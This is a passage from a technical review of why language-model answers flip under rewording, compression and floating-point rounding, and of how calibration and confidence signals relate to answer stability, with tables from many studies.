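On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under conventional scoring. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with 0.5 points with the judge. Conventional scoring worked well on the mathematics benchmark, where the software could recognise equivalent expressions, so the problem was poor matching rather than automatic scoring in general.

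Poor scoring could also create a false link between margins and flips. If a template asks for a full sentence but the researcher compares the probabilities of the answer letters as the next token, all the letters may be improbable and their ranking may be a poor guide to the written answer. The margin could then be narrow and the recorded answer could change, even though the model would have written the same answer each time. Mixing scoring methods carries a related risk. In PSF-Med, Sadanandan and Behzadan used the first token when their keyword search failed, so they might have scored the original and a paraphrase differently.

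But Hua and colleagues mainly measured accuracy over whole benchmarks, where opposite flips cancel out. Their human annotations allow a check on individual questions. Annotators marked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Correctness was the same under every template for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but for only 52% of the GPQA questions and 68% of the mathematics questions. Hua and colleagues describe this agreement as high. By the any-paraphrase rule, however, about half of the GPQA questions flipped, and neither random sampling nor automatic scoring can explain those flips. (The mathematics templates also used different worked examples, so wording was not the only change there.)

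Later work has partly accepted their argument. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) agrees that scoring may produce some apparent sensitivity, and keeps the set of possible outputs fixed when it varies the instructions. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) does not reply to Hua and colleagues directly, but it found substantial sensitivity in newer models while always asking for an answer letter. Across six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most harmful word-level edit, such as a typing error or extra spaces, reduced accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5. The most harmful paraphrase reduced it by 0.4 and 5.7 points, respectively. Choosing the worst of several edits exaggerates these losses somewhat, for the same reason that choosing the worst 10% of questions does.

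Romanou and colleagues also split the variation in correctness into differences between questions and changes within the same question. Changes within questions accounted for roughly half of the variation in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. They ran each prompt only once, so where generation was random, these shares include variation that would appear even if the same prompt were rerun. They therefore treat the shares as upper limits on the effect of the prompt.

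## Do near-ties also explain flips from compression, rounding and long reasoning?

Compressing a model or running it on different hardware shifts its logits even when the prompt stays the same. If the near-tie explanation is general, these shifts should flip the same kind of item as a rewording does, and they mostly do when they are small. When a model reasons at length before answering, near-ties still matter, but they occur during the reasoning, and the margin at the final answer is a poor measure of them.

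### Compression

Developers often compress a model by *quantization*, which stores its weights (the numbers it learned in training) with fewer bits. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared five 16-bit chat models with versions compressed by six quantization schemes. Accuracy usually changed by less than two percentage points, but a much larger share of answers changed. The table shows their MMLU results for one 4-bit scheme, with margins in percentage points of probability.

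| Model | Change in accuracy | All answers that changed | Right answers that changed | Wrong answers that changed | Average margin, right answers | Average margin, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | −1.5 | 16.6% | 12.8% | 19.9% | 71.5 | 49.3 |
| Llama2-13b | −1.3 | 12.6% | 8.7% | 16.9% | 72.0 | 43.5 |
| Llama2-70b | −0.8 | 8.1% | 5.0% | 13.2% | 75.8 | 43.4 |
| Yi-6b | −2.1 | 15.4% | 10.3% | 23.9% | 72.0 | 36.3 |
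| Yi-34b | −1.6 | 9.4% | 6.0% | 19.4% | 82.4 | 46.9 |

In every model, wrong answers had narrower margins than correct ones and changed more often. Dutta and colleagues also plotted changes against the margin for Llama2-70b and found that answers with narrow margins were the most likely to change.

They use this to explain why accuracy barely fell. After compression, 3.2% of all Llama2-70b's answers went from right to wrong and 2.4% from wrong to right. The gap might be expected to be much larger, since most answers were right to begin with and a right answer can change to any of three wrong ones. But wrong answers changed more often than right ones, and about half of those that changed became right, compared with the third expected if they had moved to another option at random. This would happen if the right answer was often a close runner-up.

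The averages don't show how many of the changed answers were near-ties. A gap of 36 to 49 points is wide, though many of the wrong answers may have had much narrower gaps.

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* reports a larger and more exact test on 802 altered copies of 19 models. The alterations included quantization, removing layers and adding random noise to the weights. Each copy read the same text as the original model, and a flip was a change in the most probable next token. The approximation given earlier, in which the flip rate is the density of near-ties multiplied by half the average shift, predicted these flips well. On five sets of text, the typical observed rate was 0.93 to 1.09 times the predicted rate, with no constant fitted to the flips. Compression also decreased narrow margins about as often as it increased them, which supports the assumption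 that $\mu$ is close to zero.

These are flips in single tokens, which may or may not affect an answer. Two ways of removing weights from Gemma-3-4B produced nearly the same token flip rate on GSM8K, but one reduced accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) used each item's original margin to predict whether its answer would flip when layers were removed from a small model that picks an option in a single pass. The AUROC was 0.98 with four layers removed and 0.91 with eight removed. Only 0.4% and 2.4% of items flipped, respectively, so if the test used the 500 synthetic items in the accompanying chart, the AUROCs are based on only two and twelve flips. Removing eight layers also shrank the margins to about a tenth of their original size, but few answers flipped because individual margins deviated only slightly from this overall shrinkage.

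When compression damages a model badly, the margin no longer predicts which decisions flip. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) tested image classifiers converted to 8-bit versions. Where the conversion preserved accuracy, it flipped 2.4% to 4.1% of decisions, and the margin predicted which ones. Conversions that ruined accuracy also flipped confident decisions. Language models reach a similar point with 2-bit weights, which changed 94% to 100% of token choices in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*.

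### How rounding changes a token

Even an uncompressed model can give different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just large enough to round the total up to 1.0078. If the computer starts with 1 and adds the small numbers separately, the total rounds back to 1 each time.

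A language model performs a vast number of such additions for every token. Servers process several users' requests in batches, and the software divides up the sums differently for different batch sizes. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different logits depending on how many other requests are in its batch. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, eliminated this variation on a given device by making the order of addition independent of batch size, which slowed the main calculations by about 20%. Changing the type or number of graphics processors can also change the order of addition.

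These differences are harmless unless the top two tokens are almost tied. In BF16, logits of the usual size can only take values 0.0625 to 0.25 apart, so close scores often round to the same number. According to *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, the top two tokens were exactly tied at a median of 1.16% of steps.

Yuan and colleagues show one such case. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, a margin of 0.125 logits, which is a single rounding step for logits between 16 and 32. In another run on the same question, "have" was at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%, so the model wrote "have". After that, the two runs were continuing different text, so their later tokens could differ for reasons other than rounding.

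Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy by running four models on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, with the models always choosing the most probable token. The table gives the standard deviations across these combinations on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. FP32 is a more precise 32-bit format.

| Model | Accuracy, BF16 (points) | Accuracy, FP32 (points) | Response length, BF16 (tokens) |
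|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.2 | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.6 | 0 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 0 | 119 |

Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the largest figure corresponds to about three problems. On the 500 problems of MATH500, no model's standard deviation exceeded 1.6 points. But opposite flips cancel out in these totals. More than 90% of the Qwen reasoning model's MATH500 responses diverged somewhere across the 12 BF16 setups, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

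Yuan and colleagues attribute the divergence to small gaps between the top two tokens, which they found were common in reasoning models. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the small model TinyLlama on 100 GSM8K problems in BF16 and in FP16, another 16-bit format, and 59 responses differed. Where the text diverged, the median gap between the top two tokens was about 0.00001 logits, and the gap was exactly zero in 30 cases. At matched steps in the responses that stayed the same, the median gap was 5.9 logits.

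The rounding error in the model's hidden states was about the same size in both groups, so perturbations of similar size produced different outcomes depending on the margin. Most studies of rewording lack this comparison.

### A few forks in a long answer

In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) measured how often a change in batch size flips a token. Counting only the steps before two responses diverged, they found flips at 0.3% to 1.3% of steps in five models. In four of the models, the two competing tokens were the top two in at least 94% of flips.

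Even a low flip rate per token makes divergence likely in a long answer. Llama-3.1-8B's rate on MATH500 is 0.48% per token. If each token flipped independently at that rate, 62% of 200-token responses and 99% of 1,000-token responses would contain at least one flip.

Most later differences follow from these few divergences. Chu and colleagues corrected the model's token and stored state only at the true points of divergence, and an average of 0.9 to 2.4 corrections per response made the whole text identical to the reference.

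However, near-ties are much more common than flips. To catch every flip in Llama-3.1-8B by rechecking narrow-margin tokens, Chu and colleagues had to recheck 18.6% of all tokens, although only about 0.5% flipped. For a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, they had to recheck 49.5%. About 10% of the flips in that model involved a token outside the top 50, and these are hard to call near-ties.

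Text can fork without changing the final answer. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, only 41 of TinyLlama's 100 responses were identical in BF16 and FP16, but 58 reached the same final number. On a programming benchmark, Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical code for only 26% of problems, but the test result was the same for 98%. Forks had more effect on Qwen2.5-3B's mathematics answers. It solved nine of 100 GSM8K problems only in BF16 and ten only in FP16, so correctness changed on 19 problems while accuracy moved by one point. Llama-3.2-3B, which was much more accurate on the benchmark, had only two such changes.

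The compression results also suggest that written reasoning gives small shifts more chances to change the answer. Compressing Llama2-70b-chat to 8 bits changed whether its answer was correct on 3.3% of MMLU questions, where it chose a letter immediately, and on 12.5% of GSM8K problems, where it wrote out several steps. GSM8K was also harder for this model, which may account for some of the difference.

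### Where is the margin when a model reasons?

After a model has written "so the total is 42", the next answer token is almost certain to be 42. Its probability measures how clearly the reasoning leads to that answer, and says little about whether the model would reach 42 again. If $r$ is a possible chain of reasoning for question $q$, the overall probability of answer $a$ is

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\,P(a \mid q, r).$$

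The probabilities at the final token are only $P(a \mid q, r)$ for the one chain that the model wrote. Suppose that 55% of chains lead to 42 and 45% to 36, and each chain makes its own answer 99% probable. Every run then ends with a margin of about 98 percentage points, although the two answers are only about 10 points apart when averaged over all chains.

The margins of tokens within the reasoning are a poor substitute. A close choice between "know" and "have" may only affect style, while a close choice between adding and multiplying could determine the answer. A researcher would have to continue the text from both tokens to find out whether the choice changes the answer.

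Sampling complete responses avoids this problem. The margin is then the gap between the shares of the two most frequent final answers:

$$\hat{m} = \frac{n_{(1)} - n_{(2)}}{n}.$$

For example, a model answers a question 20 times and gives 42 in 11 runs, 36 in seven and 40 in two. The margin is $(11 - 7)/20$, or 20 percentage points. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.55 + 0.35 - 0.20^2}{20}} \approx 0.21,$$

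so 20 runs barely establish which answer is ahead. If the observed shares were the true ones, another 20 runs of the same prompt would put 36 ahead of 42 about 14% of the time and produce a tie about 6% of the time.

Even if a model gives the same answer in all 20 runs, other answers could have a combined probability of up to 14% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). Twenty runs can therefore identify many near-ties but cannot show that an answer is very stable. The margin also depends on the temperature, and the flips need to come from separate runs.

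### Does more reasoning make answers more stable?

Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiment with meaningless text while varying the amount of reasoning. Asking gpt-4.1 to reason step by step reduced its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points, after correction for sampling noise. On the 10% of questions where accuracy fell most, the average drop shrank from 19.7 to 6.4 points. The reductions were smaller on SimpleQA's factual questions, where instability fell from 3.1 to 1.7 points and the average drop on the worst-affected 10% fell from 11.8 to 7.6.

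The kinds of error may explain this difference. Zhang and colleagues had a language model classify the errors on questions where gpt-5.4's accuracy changed by more than 20 points. Without reasoning, 62% of the errors that the added text introduced on MMLU-Pro were calculation mistakes, which a model can often avoid by working through the steps. On SimpleQA, 96% were false facts, and more reasoning can't reliably supply a fact the model doesn't know.

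Going from no reasoning to low reasoning effort sharply reduced gpt-5.4's instability and its worst drops on MMLU-Pro, but going from medium to high effort did not reduce the worst drops for either gpt-5.4 or gpt-5.5. At high effort, gpt-5.4 made few calculation errors but still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

Reasoning can thus make the answer more repeatable even as the text becomes less so. It adds places where the text can diverge, but it also lets the model correct mistakes, so different chains reach the same answer. The experiment does not show whether reasoning widened the margins between final answers or made the added text shift those margins less.

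Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, approach the question mathematically. They treat reasoning as a repeated calculation $f$, in which each step computes a new hidden state $h$ from the previous one and the prompt $x$. They assume that

$$\|f(h_1, x_1) - f(h_2, x_2)\| \leq \gamma\|h_1 - h_2\| + C\|x_1 - x_2\|.$$

This is a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast the output can change. A difference in the previous state carries over by a factor of at most $\gamma$, and a difference in the prompt adds at most $C$ times its size. They also assume that $\gamma < 1$, so inherited differences fade. After $K$ steps, a prompt perturbation of size $\|\delta\|$ changes the hidden state by at most

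$$\left(A\gamma^K + \frac{C}{1-\gamma}(1-\gamma^K)\right)\|\delta\|,$$

where $A$ is the largest change after the first step per unit of perturbation. The first term fades as the reasoning gets longer. The second remains, because every step uses the altered prompt again. If the answer can survive a change of size $R$ in the hidden state, then even with unlimited reasoning the bound guarantees stability only for perturbations up to $R(1-\gamma)/C$. Here $R$ has the role of the margin, so this is again a margin divided by a sensitivity.

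Wang and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning dampens perturbations but cannot eliminate them. Their theorem supports this less strongly than they suggest. The bound falls with more steps only if $A$ is greater than $C/(1-\gamma)$. But the first step starts from the same zero state for both prompts, so under their own condition $A$ can be no greater than $C$, which is too small for the bound to fall. For example, with $\gamma = 0.5$ and $A = C = 1$, the bound rises from 1.5 after one step towards 2. The theorem also doesn't prove that some effect must remain, because the actual effect could reach zero even if its upper bound does not.

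Their experiments offer some direct support for dampening. They measured how much a model's answers to a question varied across prompts, on a scale where 0 means every prompt produced the same answer. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.37 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 0.47 on GPQA. A version trained to produce long reasoning scored 0.16 on MATH and 0.37 on GPQA. However, that training also raised accuracy on MATH from 46% to 65%, so longer reasoning may not be the only reason the answers became more stable.

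## Does calibration show which answers will hold?

Calibration shows how often answers at a given confidence are right, but not whether a particular answer would stay the same if the question were reworded. Confidence can still help identify fragile answers, but its usefulness for this depends on how it ranks the questions, and the most common way of improving calibration leaves that ranking almost unchanged.

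### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE), which Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, credit to a 2017 study of neural network classifiers by Guo and colleagues. A researcher sorts a model's answers into $M$ bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there. The error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

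$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total. Here is an invented example with 100 answers.

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 50% | 45% | 5 points | 1 point |
| Middle | 30 | 70% | 60% | 10 points | 3 points |
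| High | 50 | 94% | 84% | 10 points | 5 points |

The ECE is 9 points, and the model is overconfident in every bin.

Each bin is an average, so a low ECE can hide large errors on particular kinds of question. Suppose a model is right on 90% of history questions and 60% of physics questions, and reports exactly those figures as its confidence. Its ECE is zero, but it gives every physics answer the same 60% confidence, so its confidence doesn't show which of those answers are wrong or fragile.

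### Calibrated but unstable, stable but miscalibrated

Calibration is an average over many questions, usually in one wording each, so it doesn't measure stability, which is whether a model's answer to one question stays the same across many wordings. It is easy to construct a model with either property but not the other.

Suppose a model answers every yes/no question with 80% confidence and gets 80% of them right in any one wording, so its ECE is zero. If the questions it gets wrong change at random from one wording to the next, two wordings of the same question get different answers 32% of the time ($2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2$). Across the original wording and five paraphrases, about 74% of questions flip at least once. A second model that answers yes to everything with 99% confidence, on a test where half the correct answers are no, has an ECE of 49 points but never flips.

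The first model is less far-fetched than it sounds. In the X-ray tests by Sadanandan and Behzadan, the original MedGemma-4B was 79% accurate but flipped on 74% of the questions. (It was not well calibrated, though, with an ECE of 15.9 points.)

Accurate confidence limits how often answers flip between two wordings of a question, provided the confidence is high for both. When the answers differ, at least one is wrong. If a group of questions gets 95% confidence in both wordings, and that confidence is accurate for the group in each, then 5% of the answers to each wording are wrong, so at most 10% of the questions can get different answers. But a user who has seen only the first wording doesn't know whether the second would also get 95% or would get 55%.

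### Temperature scaling cannot prevent a flip

The simplest way to improve calibration is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A value of $T$ above 1 lowers the model's confidence and a value below 1 raises it. Researchers choose the $T$ that makes the correct answers to a separate set of labelled questions most probable.

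Dividing every logit by the same positive number never changes which is largest, so a model that always gives its top answer gives the same answers after scaling. In the example from the first section, option A led option B by 0.2 logits until an edit raised B by 0.3. With $T = 2$, the lead is 0.1 and the shift is 0.15. Scaling lowers A's confidence before the edit from 46% to 36%, but B still wins after the edit. In the shift model, scaling divides the margin and the sensitivity $\sigma$ by the same number, so their ratio and the chance of a flip stay the same.

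Temperature has a different effect when a model samples its answers. If a developer also used $T = 2$ for sampling, the less probable answers would appear more often, so repeated runs would agree less.

Other calibration methods can change the answer. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned T5, an early language model, to improve its probabilities. When asked which process produces oxygen and sugar, the original model gave "respiration" a probability of about 100%. The fine-tuned model gave the correct answer, "photosynthesis", a probability of 83%.

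### Calibration under French misspellings

Yu and colleagues fitted a temperature for each model on 840 French questions, then tested that temperature on the 3,360 questions they used to count flips. They also fitted separate temperatures on misspelled versions of the 840 questions. The table shows the results for heavy misspelling, with ECE in percentage points.

| Model | Temperature fitted on originals | Temperature fitted on misspelled versions | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling with the original temperature | Answers that changed |
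|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.15 | 1.17 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 5.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.22 | 1.22 | 6.0 | 2.6 | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 4.6 | 1.5 | 4.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 2.03 | 2.10 | 24.2 | 5.6 | 11.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.89 | 1.81 | 16.8 | 6.1 | 6.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 2.38 | 2.37 | 16.6 | 3.1 | 5.4% |

The temperatures hardly change, and those fitted on correctly spelled text also work on misspelled text. This is useful for a developer who has no labelled misspellings, but it is little help in predicting which answers will flip. Temperature scaling cut Gemma-3-27B's ECE by more than four fifths without changing any answers. Before scaling, that model's ECE was about three times Qwen3-8B's, yet fewer of its answers flipped.

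ECE can improve while answers change. Under heavy misspelling, Qwen3-14B's ECE improved from 6.5 points on the original questions to 6.0, although its accuracy fell by 1.3 points.

The overall figure can also stay stable while calibration changes within one confidence range. Among Qwen3-14B's answers with 40% to 50% confidence, average confidence was about 46% on both the original and the heavily misspelled questions, but accuracy fell from 51% to 34%. The model was therefore slightly underconfident on the original questions and clearly overconfident on the misspelled ones, at the same average confidence.

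But the bin doesn't contain the same questions both times. A question answered correctly at 55% confidence might, once misspelled, get a wrong answer at 45%, which would put it in this bin as an error. Most flips start from narrow margins, so flipped answers should tend to end up in the low-confidence bins, which may explain part of the fall. Chance may also explain some of it, because Yu and colleagues do not give the bin's size and picked it as an illustration from ten bins in each of six models.

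Correcting the text can undo a flip where scaling cannot, because correction changes the logits themselves. Yu and colleagues ran the misspelled questions through LanguageTool, a spelling and grammar checker. For Qwen3-8B under heavy misspelling, this turned 83 wrong answers into right ones and 52 right answers into wrong ones. A correction is itself an edit, so it can push a near-tie either way. Accuracy still rose in all six models, by 0.2 to 0.9 points.

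### What post-training does to confidence

Developers first train a *base model* to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and give good answers. Most recent evidence suggests that this second stage, *post-training*, makes models more accurate but worse calibrated.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU. It tested the tuned versions with and without the chat template, the formatting that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. Instruction tuning alone raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1. The chat template raised ECE by another 2.7 points. ECE rose most in Gemma 3 4B, from 6 points in the base model to 42 in the tuned model with the template.

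These figures are not comparable with the French ones. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues counted the probability of all four options, whereas Yu and colleagues counted only that of the chosen answer. Yu and colleagues also averaged log-probabilities over the tokens of a code such as "A)". If the letter and the bracket are separate tokens and the bracket is almost certain, averaging halves the log-probability gap between two letters, which has the same effect as a temperature of 2. That could be one reason the Qwen3 models look much better calibrated in French.

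Other studies follow the change through the stages of post-training. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tracked Mistral and Llama models through training on example answers, then preferences between answers, then rewards for answers that a program can check. The last two stages increased the number of confident errors by up to 13.7 times, while first-token margins widened from stage to stage. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with the same kind of checkable reward. The model's accuracy improved, but its calibration error on competition mathematics rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

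*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes poor calibration to incentives. Most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing, and developers who optimise for accuracy don't notice changes in calibration. Poor calibration may be reversible, since in *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) further training on example answers restored calibrated confidence in a Qwen3-4B model that had already been through reinforcement learning.

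The widening margins are the most relevant of these findings to the near-tie explanation, but wider margins make answers more stable only if the shifts do not grow with them. A 3-logit margin may therefore protect an answer to different degrees in a base model and in its chat version.

### Answer logits and stated confidence

A developer who wants to find doubtful answers can read the model's logits or ask the model how sure it is. Two studies from Google DeepMind examine what these signals measure.

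Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, asked whether the margin between two answer logits reflects the evidence for the answer. They tested four image-reading models on simple choices, such as which of two patches had the higher contrast. At each level of difficulty, they generated many images that differed only in irrelevant details, such as random noise and small changes of position. In all four models, among images of equal difficulty, answers with wider logit margins were more likely to be right.

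They also found that as the images got easier, the margins on correct answers widened and the margins on wrong answers generally narrowed, though in one combination of model and task the margins on wrong answers stayed flat. The shift model predicts the same pattern, because irrelevant details seldom push the margin of an easy image past zero, and when they do, the margin ends up only just past it. The irrelevant details have much the same role as a rewording, but each image is a separate item, so this is not a direct test of flips.

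The pattern also appeared when two of the models judged which of two cities had more people, although Qwen2.5 7B was right on only 62% of the 50,000 pairs. It held only partly for questions about blurred scenes of several objects, where wider margins still went with correct answers but the margins on errors did not narrow as the images became clearer. Kumaran and colleagues point out that calibration cannot show what a signal represents, because a score can match accuracy without reflecting the evidence for each answer. The model that reports its average accuracy for each subject is an example.

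Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence. In a later step, the models saw their answer again and either committed to it or withdrew it and said "I don't know". In four models that did not reason before answering, confidence computed from the logits predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. One model, Gemma 4 31B, rated its confidence at 100 for more than 98% of its answers on one benchmark.

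Stated confidence predicted whether the model would withdraw its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. When the models chose from a scale of ten labels, the AUROC for withdrawal was higher than the AUROC for correctness in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, by 0.05 to 0.26. Kumaran then removed the part of stated confidence that the logits could account for. The remainder still predicted withdrawal (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (median 0.49).

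So a model's stated confidence of 95% may mainly indicate that it will keep its answer when it is shown that answer again. This kind of stability differs from giving the same answer to a reworded question, which Kumaran did not test.

Logits no longer had an advantage in models that reasoned first. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than logits in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compare them. This fits the earlier point that the margin at the final answer is a poor measure of uncertainty once a model has reasoned.

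Stated confidence also depends on the prompt. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer either as their own reply or as part of the user's message. When it appeared as the model's own, the average stated confidence was 18 points higher on a percentage scale and 27 points higher on a scale from "very low" to "very high". As a remedy, they propose presenting the model's answer as the user's. Two stated confidences are therefore comparable only if the prompts had the same format.

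### Agreement across samples and paraphrases

Developers can't see the logits of some commercial models, but they can ask the same question several times and treat agreement among the answers as confidence. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, drew five answers to each of 130 prompts from four models and calculated the entropy of the answers. Entropy detected errors with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.80, depending on the model. It worked very well for instructions about format (0.96), where an answer either complied or didn't, and much worse for multiple-choice questions (0.66).

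A variation is to reword the question each time. SPUQ and *Just Rephrase It* were early methods of this kind. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) gives a simple version with five rewordings, in which confidence in the chosen answer $\hat{y}$ is the share of wordings that produce it:

$$C(\hat{y}) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\mathbf{1}[\tilde{y}_i = \hat{y}],$$

where $\tilde{y}_i$ is the answer to wording $i$ and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise. If four wordings give "Paris" and one gives "Lyon", confidence in "Paris" is 80%.

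Paraphrase agreement comes closest of these signals to measuring stability directly, but five wordings are a small sample. Even if all five produce the same answer, the chance that a new wording produces a different one could be as high as 45% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, assuming the wordings are independent).

Paraphrasing a question has been no better than repeating it for predicting whether an answer is correct. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) compared several methods of predicting correctness on 16 models and six benchmarks. Their method puts an irrelevant sentence on the same topic before the question and measures how much the distribution of answers changes. For example, they began an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace with a remark about tourists at an ancient castle. The table gives each method's average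 AUROC for telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

| Benchmark | Stated confidence | Repeated samples | Paraphrases | Added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| FActScore (long factual answers) | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual answers) | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
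| CommonsenseQA | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| MMLU high school statistics | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Paraphrasing did slightly worse than repeated sampling on every benchmark, perhaps partly because of faulty paraphrases. The added sentence did best on all of them, though some of its signal may come from sampling noise, which is greatest on uncertain questions.

Agreement of either kind is a poor measure of accuracy when a model repeats the same mistake. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in all five wordings, its paraphrase confidence is 100%, which correctly reflects the answer's stability even though the answer is wrong. This problem seems to matter most on difficult facts. On SimpleQA Verified, the ECE of paraphrase agreement was 41 points, compared with 16 on SVAMP.

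The wording of the answers can mislead in the opposite direction, by making a model's confidence in a correct answer look too low. Jiang and colleagues asked T5 to describe someone who had practised for months before a driving test. The correct option had a probability of 4% when it read "devoted" and 94% when it read "dedicated". To correct for this, they added up the probabilities of several paraphrases of each option. Unlike temperature scaling, this can change which option ranks first, so it could prevent some flips.

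### Withholding uncertain answers

The most practical use of confidence is to decide which answers to withhold. Sadanandan and Behzadan ranked the answers of their fine-tuned MedGemma-4B by entropy and withheld the least certain. When the model answered only the most certain 80% of the PadChest questions, 3.3% of its answers were wrong, compared with 8.6% for the full set. The flip rate roughly halved, from 12.1% to 5.7%. (The starting flip rate matches their strictest definition of a paraphrase, which leaves out negated wordings.)

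The model withheld about 172 of 861 answers. Roughly 51 of these were wrong, and 65 flipped under paraphrase. The cut-off therefore caught more than 60% of the answers that flipped and missed about 39. It also withheld about 120 correct answers.

Temperature scaling reduced this model's ECE on PadChest from 11.1 points to 3.6, but it could not improve the selection. With two options, scaling keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so the least certain 20% are the same answers before and after. Scaling would matter if a hospital used a fixed rule, such as withholding any answer below 90% confidence, because it would change how many answers are withheld.

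In the contrast experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B ranked its answers well but set its cut-off badly. The researchers told it to withdraw an answer unless it had at least a 60% chance of being right. The model withdrew 87.7% of its answers, and the rest were 99.95% accurate, up from 92.2% for the full set. Its choices closely followed the logit margin, overlapping by 91.6% with a rule that withdrew the answers with the narrowest margins. But 91.2% of the withdrawn answers were correct, so if the model had applied the 60% rule accurately, it would have kept most of them.

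Calibrated confidence cannot supply a cut-off for flips, because 95% confidence implies a 5% error rate but nothing definite about how often rewording changes the answer. A developer has to reword a sample of questions, measure how often answers at each margin change, and set the cut-off from those rates. To test whether such a cut-off carries over to new questions, Sadanandan and Behzadan chose a much stricter one on a random half of PadChest and applied it to the other half. The model then answered only 21% of the questions, with an error rate of 0.6% and a flip rate of 1.6%. They advise setting the cut-off again at each hospital.

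## Are high-confidence answers stable?

A developer who withholds a model's least certain answers relies on the rest being stable, but findings on whether they are seem to conflict. In the French benchmark, fewer than 1% of the wider-margin correct answers became wrong in most models, while in another study counter-arguments overturned 97% of one model's correct answers. Much of the apparent conflict comes from researchers asking four different questions, which the precipitation example from the first section is used to illustrate here.

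| Property | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Answer stability | Does the top answer stay the same after a harmless edit? | "Wind" becomes "Snow" after a typing error |
| Probability stability | Does the answer keep its probability? | "Wind" stays on top but falls from 95% to 70% |
| Resistance | Does the answer survive misleading context or argument? | The model drops "Wind" after reading a case for "Snow" |
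| Correctness | Is the answer right? | The model answers "Snow" in every wording |

The near-tie explanation is about answer stability. An answer can have that property and lack any of the other three.

### Mild rewording

The strongest evidence that confident answers stay the same after small edits comes from the French misspellings. As reported earlier, answers outside the lowest-margin quarter had low flip rates. The table gives the approximate counts behind those rates, calculated from Yu and colleagues' flip totals and each model's accuracy.

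| Model | Correct answers outside the lowest-margin quarter | Became wrong, light edits | Became wrong, heavy edits | Rate, heavy edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | about 1,860 | 6 | 16 | 0.9% |
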